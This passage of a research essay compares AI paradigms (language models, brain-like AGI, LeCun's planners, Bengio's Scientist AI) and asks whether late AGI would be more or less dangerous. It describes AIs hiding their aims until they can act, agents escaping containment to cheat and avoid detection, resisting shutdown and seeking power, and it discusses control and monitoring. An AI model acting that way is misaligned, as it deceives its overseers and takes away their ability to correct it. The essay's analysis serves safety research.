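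He also thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody with a far larger cluster will train a less efficient system that can automate big parts of AI research. Even a simple idea can take a long time to get right. He says that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but that bringing them to their present state took many years of research.

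AlphaZero offers some support for a slower climb. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled human level at Go to far beyond the best player takes 30 to 300 times more computation. He puts that distance at 5.5 standard deviations of human ability (a measure of how widely people's abilities spread around the average). For AIs that match top human experts, he expects each tenfold increase in computation to add only about 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, the same climb would take roughly 40,000 times more computation, and people would see a good deal of middling AI along the way.

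Byrnes replied that imitation would get in the way of learning. When Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks him what he means. If a device in her brain made her repeat Bob's words whenever the same situation came up, she would learn more slowly. Being able to predict what Bob would say would help her, but Byrnes counts that as a different skill. As long as a system relies partly on imitation, he expects it to be no better than a language model and probably worse. Greenblatt answered that developers only need to find some way to use such data, whether or not the brain's algorithm can use it directly, and that language models already get better at many things by training on random computer code.

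Greenblatt's position is easier to defend because it requires only one mixture that works well enough to be worth using. The mixture's effect on safety is less clear. It could slow the transition, as Greenblatt argues. It could also give the new system human habits, as imitation does for language models, though he doesn't claim this in his comments. Byrnes would expect those habits to fade if most of the system's abilities then came from reward.

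Another commenter argued from evolution, which works in small steps and keeps a change only if it is useful at the time. If the brain's algorithm contains, say, twenty innovations, each must have been useful before the next appeared. Engineers who had found only some of them might therefore have an AGI that was very expensive to run, or one no more capable than an unskilled worker. Someone else objected that engineers copying a finished machine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place, even if the machine was first developed from cruder working versions, as the steam engine was. Byrnes replied that a half-finished brain would do nothing that language models can't already do, so nobody would be impressed until the work was nearly complete.

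In a comment under *Foom & Doom 2*, Greenblatt accepted that MuZero and language models can be very different to align. He still expects many of today's safety techniques to carry over, including training on human feedback, interpretability (working out what a network is doing from its internal activity) and control (restricting and monitoring an AI so that it can do little harm even if it tries to). Interpretability and control look like his best examples, since neither depends on the AI having picked up human kindness. But both need time and a system to practise on, so they would help much less if Byrnes is right about the speed. Human feedback is harder to transfer, because Byrnes's argument about gentle and strong pushes applies to it directly.

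### What changed in 2026

Byrnes's February 2026 post reduces the argument to a distinction between two ways an AI can find effective actions. It can imitate people, or it can use consequentialism, which here means choosing actions for their results. Reward-driven learning and planning are both forms of consequentialism, and he expects both to produce ruthless systems by default. He then says that superintelligence will be ruthless whether or not it comes from language models. If language models keep relying on imitation and never get far beyond human knowledge, a new paradigm will do so instead. If someone finds a way to push language models that far, they will have to rely on consequentialism too.

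He had already said something close to this in 2025, when he asked whether the danger of brain-like AGI was a reason to try to build AGI from language models instead. He answered no. He didn't think language models could lead to AGI. If they could, he expected developers to get there by removing the things that keep language models mild. They would let reward determine much more of the behaviour and add open-ended learning.

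The best objection to the 2026 version came from Victor Levoso in the comments. He pointed out that an optimist would expect a language model with added reward training to pursue goals, but human-like ones, because it started out by imitating humans. People invent things and pursue long projects without being ruthless, so he asked why a model couldn't imitate whatever they do when they invent something.

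Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a virtual world, with no new data from outside. The question is whether they would develop new sciences, as humanity did. They would keep coming up with new ideas and would need some way to decide which to keep. He thinks their errors would pile up if they kept whatever seemed right. If they kept whatever worked, they would be relying on consequentialism, and over the centuries it would replace more and more of what they had learned from people. A language model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but Byrnes doubts that it can imitate the learning in between in a way that would work for a subject missing from its training data.

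The weak point in Byrnes's argument is the step from keeping ideas that work to becoming ruthless. A mathematician who discards false proofs is selecting for results, but this doesn't make her less kind. Byrnes would say that human drives keep her kind, but then he has to show that a model's imitated habits couldn't keep it kind too. He offers no experiment, and he admitted to Shapira that he has to make up how this kind of learning would work in a language model, because he doesn't believe it is possible. Levoso disagreed with Byrnes only in part. He thinks language models with more reward training and perhaps some change to their memory could probably manage the box, but that their developers would likely make them ruthless by accident.

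Byrnes has conceded some points about what language models can do. He used to say that they would plateau, but in the interview he withdrew the word because they may keep improving in many ways while remaining weaker than a brain in others. He had never held a firm view of how far they would get, but supposed he would have been surprised by how capable they had become. When Shapira asked whether they could take over the world without being able to build up new fields of knowledge, Byrnes first leaned towards no, then said that perhaps he should just say he didn't know.

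The rest of his view has hardly changed. He still expects a new paradigm to go from obscurity to superintelligence in a year or two, or less, and when pressed for his P(doom) he reluctantly gave 90%. In July 2026 he added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* about the many algorithmic improvements that have made language models cheaper to train. People often take these as a sign that any paradigm would need a long series of refinements. He thinks this account is somewhat misleading even for language models, and that to the extent it is true, it is because they rely on huge amounts of data and computation, which brain-like AGI wouldn't.

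### The premise that makes later worse

On Byrnes's assumptions, the paradigm gives almost no reason to think a late AGI would be more dangerous than an early one. He doesn't expect language models ever to reach AGI as he defines it, so he would expect AGI to come from a new paradigm whether it arrived in 2031 or 2049. If a language model did reach AGI, he would expect it to have become nearly as ruthless as an AGI from a new paradigm.

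People who think a later kind of AI would be more dangerous have to believe, contrary to Byrnes, that a language model could become an AGI while still getting most of its competence, and its habits along with it, from people. Their conclusion depends more on this premise than on anything he says about graphics cards or person-years. The lapse of safeguards would make an indifferent AI harder to stop, and so widen the gap in danger between the paradigms, but if the two kinds of AI had similar motives, there would be much less harmful behavior to stop.

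In the previous section's invented example, the danger was 10% for language models and 40% for the new paradigm, which made late AGI about 20 percentage points more dangerous than early AGI. If turning a language model into an AGI took so much reward training that its danger rose to 35%, the difference would shrink to 3.4 points, even though the new paradigm would be as dangerous as before and just as likely to be the one that arrives late.

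The definition of AGI also matters here. Byrnes means a system that could do what humanity did in the sealed box. An AI could do nearly all the intellectual work of today's economy without passing that test, and a language model might do that work while keeping most of its human habits. Byrnes would bet against language models taking over even 80% of salaried jobs, but he told Shapira that he wasn't extraordinarily confident. If they did take over that much work, an early AGI could be fairly low in danger, for reasons Byrnes himself gives.

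An AGI built from language models might not stay the only AGI for long. Byrnes expects such AGIs to invent the more dangerous paradigm unless they are systematically wiser and better at cooperating than humans, which he doesn't particularly expect. A danger estimate that covers everything that follows from the first AGI has to include that successor. Early arrival through language models would then be safer only if those models helped people solve the reward-function problem, or delay the next paradigm until someone had solved it.

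## The view that a later arrival would be safer

People who expect a later AGI to be safer tend to have one of two reasons. Some think researchers and governments would use the extra years to prepare for AGI of any kind. Others believe language models are a bad way to build AGI, and that a safer kind of AI could replace them if it had time to catch up. Someone can accept one reason without the other. Byrnes, for example, would welcome more years of preparation but expects whatever replaces language models to be worse.

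### What the extra years would buy

Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), quoted earlier as saying that today's paradigm might be unusually safe, compares scenarios in which developers fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely reaches AGI first, in a world much like the present one. Governments and most industries outside software make little use of AI, and no binding international agreement covers it. Safety researchers have plenty of money but too little time to spend it well. In the 2035 scenario, people have had about a decade to get used to AI at its current level, and China may be ahead. In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and AI has long been part of the ordinary economy.

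Forethought thinks an AI takeover is probably less likely if AGI arrives later, partly because more people and money would go into preventing one. It reports that the effective altruism community, which has supplied much of both, has grown by 10 to 25% a year, and thinks similar growth could plausibly continue for another ten or twenty years. At those rates, the community's resources would be 2 to 6 times as large in 2035 as in 2027, and 6 to 56 times as large in 2045. The movement could also fade, or its values could drift.

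People would also know more, after eight to eighteen more years of work in mathematics, philosophy and computer security than in the 2027 scenario, perhaps with help from AI. How much this would help depends on what sort of problem alignment is. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in August 2019, Christiano said that few clearly stated problems about algorithms still look really hard after ten years of work, unless they are impossible. If alignment is like that, the years between 2027 and 2035 could matter a great deal. Rohin Shah, who summarised the conversation in the Alignment Newsletter, agreed about clearly stated problems but doubted that alignment is one, because nobody has defined it without intuitive ideas such as "trying to do something".

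Christiano guessed that failure to align AI would reduce the future's expected value by about 10%, though he said he had made the number up. He thought the loss would be greater if AI came soon.

Forethought thinks the most convincing argument against this view is that the current paradigm may be safe, but it doubts that this outweighs the benefits of extra time. It doesn't estimate the size of either effect, so a reader can't tell how close they are. In the invented example earlier, preparation had to remove nearly three fifths of the new paradigm's danger for a later arrival to be as safe as an earlier one.

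The note ends with a table in which two researchers estimate, by date, how good the future would be if AI did not take over. On their scale, 1 means that nothing else goes badly wrong either. One researcher's estimates were 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, and the other's were 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Both sets fall after 2035, mainly because the researchers expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. The estimates don't measure takeover risk, which Forethought expects to be lower in 2045 than in 2035.

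A later arrival can therefore be safer without being better. By the first researcher's numbers, arrival in 2045 with no takeover risk would be worse than arrival in 2035, unless the risk in 2035 were above about 48%. Both researchers admit they might have ranked the dates differently on another day.

One row of the table gives the chance that fewer than twenty people end up controlling nearly all the world's resources, for instance after a coup with AI's help. Assuming no AI takeover, the first researcher puts this at 24% for 2027, 20% for 2035 and 25% for 2045. Waiting until 2045 looks less attractive to a forecaster who counts this outcome as a catastrophe.

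### Whether a late AGI would arrive more gradually

Forethought also expects AI to improve more slowly after a late start. This matters for plans to have weaker, trusted AIs oversee stronger ones, because those plans need a period when AI is already useful but people can still control it.

The expectation rests partly on which parts of AI development AI automates first. Forethought thinks it will probably automate software research before chip design or chip production. Software can improve very quickly, so an early burst of progress would be fast, while a late one would depend more on building factories. A simpler reason is that if improvements are hard to find, AGI will take longer to arrive and will then improve more slowly.

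If AGI arrives late because improvements are hard to find, that difficulty causes both the late date and the slower pace of progress, just as the AI paradigm may cause both the date and the danger. A treaty that held back development until 2045 would give researchers the extra years, but it wouldn't make improvements any harder to find. A deliberate delay might therefore be less reassuring than a late arrival that happens because AGI is hard to build.

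Shah's estimates depend heavily on the pace of progress. He gave around a 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe, even without extra work by people who focus on the long-term future. When he assumed a sudden jump in capability, he gave a 70% chance of doom, though he was far less sure of that number than of his others. He is optimistic mainly because he expects people to see problems coming and fix them. On this view, two or three years of working with AIs that were nearly powerful enough to be dangerous might do more for safety than eighteen years without such AIs.

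Byrnes gives reasons to expect that a late arrival would not be gentle. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that by the time brain-like AGI appears, the world will already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies at human speed. He also thinks that once researchers understand the brain's method in outline, they can fill in the details from about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers. By 2045 there will be more chips and more papers. On his assumptions, some of the growth in knowledge that Forethought counts as preparation would also speed up the dangerous part of AGI development. A developer with a long lead and excellent secrecy could slow down to run tests, but Byrnes thinks this would gain months at best.

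He is also unpersuaded by Forethought's tentative view that the world would be safer if weaker AIs had already spread through it. He borrows the term "free energy" for unused opportunities to gain power, such as badly secured chips or profitable businesses that nobody has started. Weaker AIs would use up some of these, but a far more capable AI would find others that they had missed. His argument depends on a large jump in ability at some point. If abilities rose in many small steps, each new system would find little left to take, but he doesn't think progress will be nearly that gradual.

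### What preparation carries over

Two decades of preparation could still be aimed at the wrong kind of AI, though some of it would be useful whatever algorithm AGI used. Secure computer networks and defences against engineered diseases would hinder any hostile AI, and officials who had dealt with AI for years would presumably react faster to a new kind of AI.

Specific rules may carry over less well than the institutions that enforce them. Byrnes expects that somebody could train an AGI on a few chips, which rules that target huge data centres would miss. Byrnes also points out that a brain-like AGI would keep learning, so it might later work out how to do something dangerous that it couldn't do during a safety test. A government agency with the power to demand tests would still be worth having, but it would have to replace most of the tests.

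Safety researchers may also have less influence if AGI arrives later. Many of them work at or with the companies now leading, and Forethought expects them to lose influence if governments take over the leading projects or China takes the lead. A new paradigm might come from a group they have never dealt with.

General theory is more likely to remain useful under a new paradigm. For example, an account of which rewards lead an agent to deceive people would apply to any AI that learns mainly from reward. Byrnes's research on human social drives would be less useful if the next paradigm had no reward function.

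Much of the practical work on language models depends on text. Developers give a model principles in plain English, read the reasoning it writes before it answers, and adjust habits that it learned from human writing. These methods would have no obvious application to a system that didn't begin with text. Ryan Greenblatt, who expects interpretability and control to carry over, adds in a comment under *Foom & Doom 2* that a MuZero-like paradigm would probably use language models as a component. Developers could then keep some of their existing safeguards, though how much this helped would depend on whether the language model chose the system's goals or only answered questions for the part that did.

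Robin Hanson, an economist whose interview Shah also summarised in the Alignment Newsletter, thinks most safety work is wasted until the problem is clear or researchers have a concrete design. Until then, he would have perhaps a hundred people keep watch. If he is right, the time that matters for safety work is the time between the appearance of the winning design and AGI. If a language model reached AGI in 2035, researchers would have had well over a decade to study that kind of system. If a new paradigm first showed promise in 2043 and reached AGI in 2045, they would have had two years, even though AGI arrived ten years later.

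### A deeper theory of intelligence

If language models are an especially dangerous route to AGI, a change of paradigm could make late AGI safer even if preparation achieved little. This hope fits the view of those researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who thought that aligning a prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Shah's summary of Christiano's interview with AI Impacts explains their pessimism. Most machine-learning researchers expect to try many things until something works, but MIRI expects this to yield only solutions that appear to work, since an AI that was hiding its aims until it could act on them would pass the same tests as an honest one.

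On this view, builders would have to know in advance, from theory, what their system would pursue. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, writes in *AGI Ruin* that none of the difficulties he lists would be impossible to overcome with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He draws a comparison with the early decades of neural networks, when most researchers used a complicated function called a sigmoid, which passed training signals badly through many layers. Much later they adopted the ReLU, which just turns negative numbers into zero and works far better. Alignment may have equally simple solutions, but nobody has the "Textbook From The Future" that would list them. More years might help researchers find those solutions, but they still couldn't retry if the first serious failure killed everyone.

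By 2026 nobody had such a theory, and MIRI itself had largely moved from technical research to campaigning for an international halt. Safety may not require one, either. Adam Gleave, another researcher in Shah's summaries, gave about a 10% chance to the view that any design not based on mathematical principles will be unsafe, which he called a caricature of MIRI's position. Christiano was more hopeful about interpretability and about training AIs on deliberately difficult cases, and he wasn't yet convinced that the problem had a fundamental difficulty these methods couldn't solve.

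MIRI's position gives little reason to think a new paradigm would be safer in itself. Engineers could discover brain-like AGI by trial and error, as they did language models, and it would fail the same standard. A later arrival helps only if the theory comes first and the people building AGI use it.

### Goals that designers write down

According to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a forum post about a talk he gave at MIT, LeCun argues that objective-driven AI (the design with a world model and a planner described earlier) would be safe and steerable because of how it chooses actions. Designers would give the planner a task and limits on what it may do along the way. While users can sometimes talk a language model out of its instructions, the planner would reject any action that it predicted would break a limit, whatever the user typed.

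Parts of the design exist. V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's colleagues at Meta released in 2025, learned from video to predict how a scene would change, then planned simple movements for a robot arm to make the scene match a picture. This did test the planning, but a picture of a cup in the right place is far easier to provide than an objective that covers everything a powerful AI should avoid.

LeCun's proposal therefore has the same problem that Byrnes describes for reward functions, because someone has to write the objective. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) argues that no human can specify an objective completely enough to exclude every harmful possibility. The limits also depend on the world model, because the planner won't reject a plan for hurting someone if the model fails to predict that harm.

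LeCun answers partly by denying that intelligence brings any desire to dominate. Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, disagrees. He thinks an agent can't succeed in a complicated world without drives such as curiosity and self-preservation, and that these lead to others, including a drive for dominance. No AGI exists yet to test either view. But even without an urge to dominate, a planner could seek control if control helped it achieve its objective.

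### Prediction without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent deep learning, would rather build AI that has no goals. His 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposes a "Scientist AI" as an alternative to the general agents the industry is trying to build, which plan and act by themselves across almost every task. A Scientist AI would explain and predict events without trying to bring any about. It could help human researchers, including those who work on safety, and act as a guardrail for agents that other people built anyway. In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it.

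Bengio and Byrnes disagree about imitation. Byrnes thinks language models are fairly safe because they copy people. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) warns that a model can copy human drives too, and can learn to seek approval when developers reward the answers users like. As a result, a weak system might flatter users, while a strong one might deceive people or resist being shut down. The two men disagree partly because Byrnes compares language models with an agent that never learned to care about anyone, while Bengio compares them with a machine that has no goals.

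Bengio's side can now cite more evidence from recent events. His *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) discusses a series of incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated cyberattacks nobody had asked for. These incidents make it harder to argue that the current paradigm is safe, but they can't show that a different one would be safer.

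LawZero relies on two choices in how it trains Scientist AI. The first is to teach the system to separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true". If a web page calls the moon landings a hoax, the system should try to explain why a person would write that, without adopting the writer's belief or motives. The second is never to reward the system for what its answers cause in the real world. Suppose the AI predicts that a bank will fail, and the bank fails because the prediction frightens customers into withdrawing their money. If training rewarded the AI for being right, it could learn to make self-fulfilling predictions. LawZero rewards the system only for how well its hypotheses explain the evidence, and calls the resulting property "consequence invariance". Separate code that people can inspect handles the wider system's searches and tool use, and a guardrail withholds any answer it rates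 as too risky.

LawZero supports this with a mathematical argument, which places it among the proposals for AI with formal safety guarantees. In the more ambitious of these, engineers would write a mathematical model of the world and an exact statement of what the AI must never do, then prove that the AI will stay within those limits. Shah has doubted that anyone can write proofs about concepts as fuzzy as those in alignment. LawZero avoids part of this difficulty because its argument is mostly about training. To cause serious harm, the system would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers, and nothing in the training pushes it to do so. LawZero concludes that, under stated conditions, the chance of producing a dangerous system by accident is extremely small.

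It is an open question whether real training runs would meet those conditions. The guardrail also brings back some of the fuzziness, since it depends on a judgment about what counts as too risky. The argument addresses only the danger of an AI deceiving people to get its way. Someone could still use its honest answers to do harm.

Scientist AI was still some way from finished in 2026. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that it would use computing resources donated by Nvidia to train and evaluate core components at scale. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described a system still in development and put LawZero's funding from philanthropists at $40 million. The case for Scientist AI is therefore theoretical so far, as is Byrnes's case against brain-like AGI.

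The money matters because, as Bengio says in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He hopes that a successful demonstration will persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of the leading models. If they did, Scientist AI could make a language-model AGI less dangerous without replacing it. A later AGI would then be safer even if it were still a language model. Meanwhile, Bengio wants companies, governments and employees of AI labs to stop developing ever more capable systems, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, published in November 2026.

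### Whether a safe design could do the work

Minai objects more generally to the hope for a safe design. He argues that to be useful in the real world, even a robot waiter or a nursing-home attendant would need to act without constant guidance, set its own sub-goals, improvise and keep learning. The same abilities would allow it to disobey and deceive. He concludes that people should settle for "bounded alignment", meaning behaviour that almost everyone finds acceptable almost all the time, and expect no more of an AGI than of a well-behaved person or a trained animal.

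This is an argument against perfect safety, but one design could still be far safer than another. Minai's standard may also be too low for a system that can outthink people, as he believes AGI will, since a single lapse could be a disaster. But he identifies the main commercial obstacle to Scientist AI. A drug company can use a predictor to find the molecule most likely to work, but a customer who wants the whole project done will prefer an agent, and a rival developer will be glad to sell one. A safe paradigm reduces the danger of late AGI only if it reaches AGI first, or if whoever gets there first by another route uses it as a guardrail.

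### How a safer image can help a dangerous paradigm

Byrnes worries that the search for safer alternatives to language models may bring brain-like AGI closer. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that progress towards brain-like AGI depends mainly on researchers who experiment with small models and publish their ideas. Public campaigns against AI are mostly about language models, so they rarely affect these researchers. A researcher who wants to replace language models can claim to be on the campaigners' side.

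Byrnes says almost everyone he can think of who does this research already describes it in words that suggest safety, such as "controllability", "robustness" or "adaptability". He believes they are generally sincere, and expects them to convince colleagues and regulators as thoroughly as they have convinced themselves. These words can be accurate. For example, a robot that still reaches the door after someone moves the furniture is robust in the ordinary engineering sense. But the same ability would help an AGI with bad aims when people tried to stop it.

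His warning applies most directly to designs like LeCun's, which combine a learned world model with a planner, as brain-like AGI would. It is harder to apply to Scientist AI, which LawZero designs on the principle that an AI can understand the world to any depth without having preferences about how the world should go. Byrnes would recognise the distinction, since the observer in his ice-cream queue example learns facts without learning what to want. Bengio thinks an AI with only this kind of understanding would be safe. But other developers could add preferences by attaching a planner, and the better Scientist AI understood the world, the more useful it would be to them.

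Byrnes gives examples of this kind of branding but doesn't estimate how much it speeds up research. If the effect is large, people who count on preparation and people who count on a safer design want opposite things before AGI arrives. Preparation benefits from slow progress on every route to AGI, but a safer design has to advance fast enough to overtake language models. If its supporters have misjudged how safe it is, they will have shortened the time available to prepare for it.

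## The view that the danger is the same for every kind of AI

Some of the most pessimistic people in the field think the kind of AI makes little difference to the danger. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a title that applies to any builder, whatever method they use. In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, Byrnes agreed with about 90% of the book, although he expects superintelligence later than they do, and from a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. So people can disagree about the date and the kind of AI and still agree that the danger is very high.

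### Competence as the source of the danger

MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 essay its staff wrote independently of the book, traces the danger to competence at long tasks. Suppose an AI is running an engineering project that takes years, and suppliers go bankrupt, the ground proves unstable, and the rules change halfway through. To finish, the AI must keep trying and be good at getting round obstacles. MIRI thinks this ability is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour. An AI that has it keeps changing the world in ways that bring about a particular outcome, whether or not it has anything like human desires.

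MIRI's example is Stockfish, the leading chess program, which never goes easy on an opponent but changes its plans at once when a move blocks them. When people remark, as they sometimes do, that ChatGPT doesn't seem to pursue goals, MIRI replies that ChatGPT is also bad at long projects and that the two facts are connected. MIRI expects AIs to look more goal-oriented as they get better at such projects, and thinks this already happened with OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that reasons at length before it answers.

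An AI with a goal would treat a person in its way like any other obstacle, including an engineer who wants to change the goal or switch the AI off. This argument is about superintelligence, but MIRI expects AI to pass through the human level quickly, as it did in Go. Within about a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon.

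The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith also describes dangerous AI without naming an architecture. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, he considers systems with three properties. The first is advanced capability, which means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering or persuasion. The second is planning, which means using a model of the world to choose actions in pursuit of objectives. The third is strategic awareness, which means that this model represents fairly accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

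A system could acquire these properties by any method, but the order in which it acquires them may depend on the kind of AI. In 2019, MuZero could plan very well within its games but had no information about the world outside them. A language model is trained on text about coups and off switches from the start, and only later becomes able to plan over days or weeks.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the usual argument in five steps, again without specifying an architecture. People can't specify exactly what they want from an AI. Whatever its objective, the AI will probably have reasons to preserve itself and gather resources. It may improve itself until it far surpasses human intelligence. When people notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it, it resists. By then it is too capable for them to win.

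The argument depends more on the kind of AI when it explains where the wrong goals come from. MIRI says that developers grow modern AIs instead of designing them, and have no way to give a system a particular goal or to check that it has that goal. These claims are about current machine learning. MIRI expects that someone could in principle build AI without these defects, but considers this a long-term hope. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that he no longer cares which method anyone uses, as long as there is good reason to believe that the result won't kill everyone. Their view is therefore that the danger is about the same for every kind of AI that people are likely to build soon, but not necessarily for every kind that could exist.

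One can also doubt that persistence at a task amounts to having one lasting goal. A coding agent may work on a bug for nine hours, then stop and wait for the next job, without pursuing one outcome across all its jobs. But an AI that runs a company for ten years has a goal that guides its actions throughout that time. MIRI's argument therefore becomes stronger as people hand over longer jobs, whichever kind of AI does them.

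Five older arguments fill in the details. Researchers made most of them before language models existed, so it is worth checking whether their premises hold for each of four paradigms: language models, reward-trained agents like MuZero, brain-like AGI, and planners with a fixed objective, like LeCun's.

### Whether a competent agent must maximise something

The most mathematical of the five relies on coherence theorems, which show that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if it were an expected-utility maximiser. Such an agent gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and always picks the action with the highest average utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known of these theorems in the 1940s.

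They considered an agent choosing between gambles and set four conditions. The agent can compare any two gambles (completeness). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity). Mixing both A and B with the same third gamble doesn't change which one it prefers (independence). Finally, no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another (continuity). An agent meets all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that it prefers A to B exactly when

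Σᵢ pᵢ u(xᵢ) > Σᵢ qᵢ u(xᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ under A, and qᵢ is its probability under B.

People usually expect an intelligent agent to meet the theorem's conditions because others could exploit an agent that didn't, though the theorem itself doesn't show that it will meet them. Suppose a woman prefers flat A to flat B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay £100 to move to a flat she prefers. She starts in C and pays to move to B, then to A, then back to C, which leaves her £300 poorer and living where she began. A superintelligence presumably wouldn't let this happen to it, so its choices should fit some utility function. An agent that maximised almost any utility function would have reasons to take control away from people.

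The standard objection is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For any system, we can define a function that gives 1 to every history of the world in which the system does what it actually would do in each situation, and 0 to every other history. The system maximises this function perfectly. In the same way, a stone maximises a function that gives 1 to histories in which it lies still, and an obedient chatbot maximises one that gives 1 to histories in which it obeys. We therefore can't tell whether an AI is dangerous just from knowing that it maximises some utility function.

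To get a substantive conclusion, one has to limit what the utility function can depend on, usually to how the world ends up. But the woman with the three flats is irrational only if all she cares about is where she ends up living. People who ride a Ferris wheel pay to return to their starting point, which is sensible because they enjoy the ride. Byrnes makes the same criticism in *Foom & Doom 2*, saying that the argument for a utility-maximising superintelligence begs the question because it assumes that the AI cares only about consequences.

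Completeness is doubtful too. Someone may have no preference between a career in law and one in music, and still have none when the law firm offers another £100 a year. If she had been exactly indifferent, the extra £100 would have made her prefer law. This gap in her preferences needn't leave her worse off, as long as she never accepts an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Some researchers hope to use such gaps for safety. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) mentions "POST agents", Elliott Thornley's design for AIs that don't resist shutdown. Such an agent would have preferences only between futures in which it runs for the same length of time, so it would have no reason to give anything up to run for longer.

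These objections do not refute a more modest argument about waste. If a hospital spends £1 million to save a life on one ward but refuses to spend £10,000 to save a life on another, it could save more lives with the same budget. Training for results will tend to remove such inconsistencies from any kind of AI. But this only makes the AI better at what it was already trying to do, and is no reason to think that it would try to take over.

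A planner with a fixed objective is designed to act like the idealised maximiser, within the limits of its search and world model. Brain-like AGI would come fairly close, because it would rank its plans by an estimate of future reward, but that estimate would keep changing as it learned. Reward-trained agents vary in how well they fit, since MuZero picks moves by their predicted score, while an agent without a planner may mostly just repeat habits that earned reward. Language models fit worst, because rewording a request or assigning them a different character can change which outcome they favour.

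### Three reasons to expect ruthless AI anyway

Even if the theorems don't show that a superintelligence would care only about results, there may be other reasons to expect this. Byrnes discusses three in *Foom & Doom 2* and says in a later forum comment that all three point in the right direction but none is conclusive.

The first reason is external competition, in which an AI that cares only about results may beat one with scruples, much as a factory that ignores pollution rules can undercut one that obeys them. Byrnes ranks this reason second in strength. He is somewhat optimistic about it because he expects a single superintelligence to stop any rival from appearing, and he doesn't think it would need to be purely ruthless to do so. He argues that John von Neumann didn't care only about consequences, and that an AI comparable to a million very fast copies of him could surely stop rivals.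 External competition would matter more if many AIs of similar strength existed for a long time, and it would then affect every kind of AI.

The second reason is that when an AI reflects on its own preferences, those about results might win out over the rest. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong, or at least overstated. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend uses all her intelligence to be one, and an AI might follow a rule such as honesty in the same way. People tend to imagine instead that it would obey the rule grudgingly, while searching for loopholes.

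A commenter under the post defended a version of internal competition. The commenter argued that an AI that objects only to committing murder itself has no particular reason to build the same objection into its successor, whereas an AI that wants more people to be alive will want its successor to want that too. The commenter compared the first objection to disgust at picking up insects, because a person who feels that disgust can still get someone else to pick them up.

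Byrnes answered that an AI might want something to remain true the whole time. An AI that wanted a certain man to end up with power might lock him up somewhere safe, gather power for itself and hand it over years later. But an AI that wanted him to keep power the whole time would have to leave him in charge, and it would build successors that did the same. The commenter still counted this as a preference about consequences, and added that Yudkowsky had never claimed that AIs would care only about the distant future. Byrnes added a note to his post to allow for this. Their disagreement is therefore partly about words, but the example shows that an AI can care about consequences without wanting to seize control.

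The third reason, which Byrnes considers very strong, is training. Training favours whatever scores highest, and in the limit the highest scores go to a system that deliberately pursues the score and nothing else. As methods improve, actual systems should get closer to that limit. But he says this argument applies only imperfectly to today's language models, and even less to earlier ones.

For brain-like AGI, he thinks it depends on what the programmers reward. By default they would reward what an AI visibly does or achieves, which would teach it to avoid getting caught. He suspects that human compassion comes from a different sort of reward that also depends on what a person is thinking. So the reason he finds most convincing is the one that depends most on the kind of AI.

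### Resources and self-preservation

Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same few subgoals. Swoboda and colleagues list self-preservation, acquiring resources, improving one's abilities and keeping one's goals unchanged. An agent can have reason to pursue these without valuing them for their own sake. For example, an AI that only wants to prove theorems can prove more if it has more computers and nobody switches it off.

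The chess engine Stockfish is a useful test of this claim. It captures material and protects its king because both help it win. But it never tries to stop anyone from unplugging the computer, even though being unplugged would end its chances of winning, because it doesn't represent anything outside the game. To seek power over people, an AI must have a goal, a model of the world that includes people, and enough time for extra resources to be useful.

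MuZero fails this test for the same reason as Stockfish. Brain-like AGI would meet all the conditions. Whether a planner with a fixed objective meets them depends on its objective and world model. Money and allies would not help a robot arm that spends ten seconds moving a cup, but they might help a planner told to maximise a company's profits over thirty years. Designers could keep the tasks short, but the planner would then be much less useful.

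Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that instrumental convergence doesn't apply to language models because they have no drive to survive or dominate. Natural selection has given living things a drive to maintain themselves, because they die if they don't. A language model, in contrast, produces text for somebody else and gets its goals from the user's prompt. But MIRI says an AI needs no survival instinct, only a goal that it can't achieve once it is off. A prompt can supply such a goal. For example, an agent asked to keep a website running for a year can't do that if it is shut down in March.

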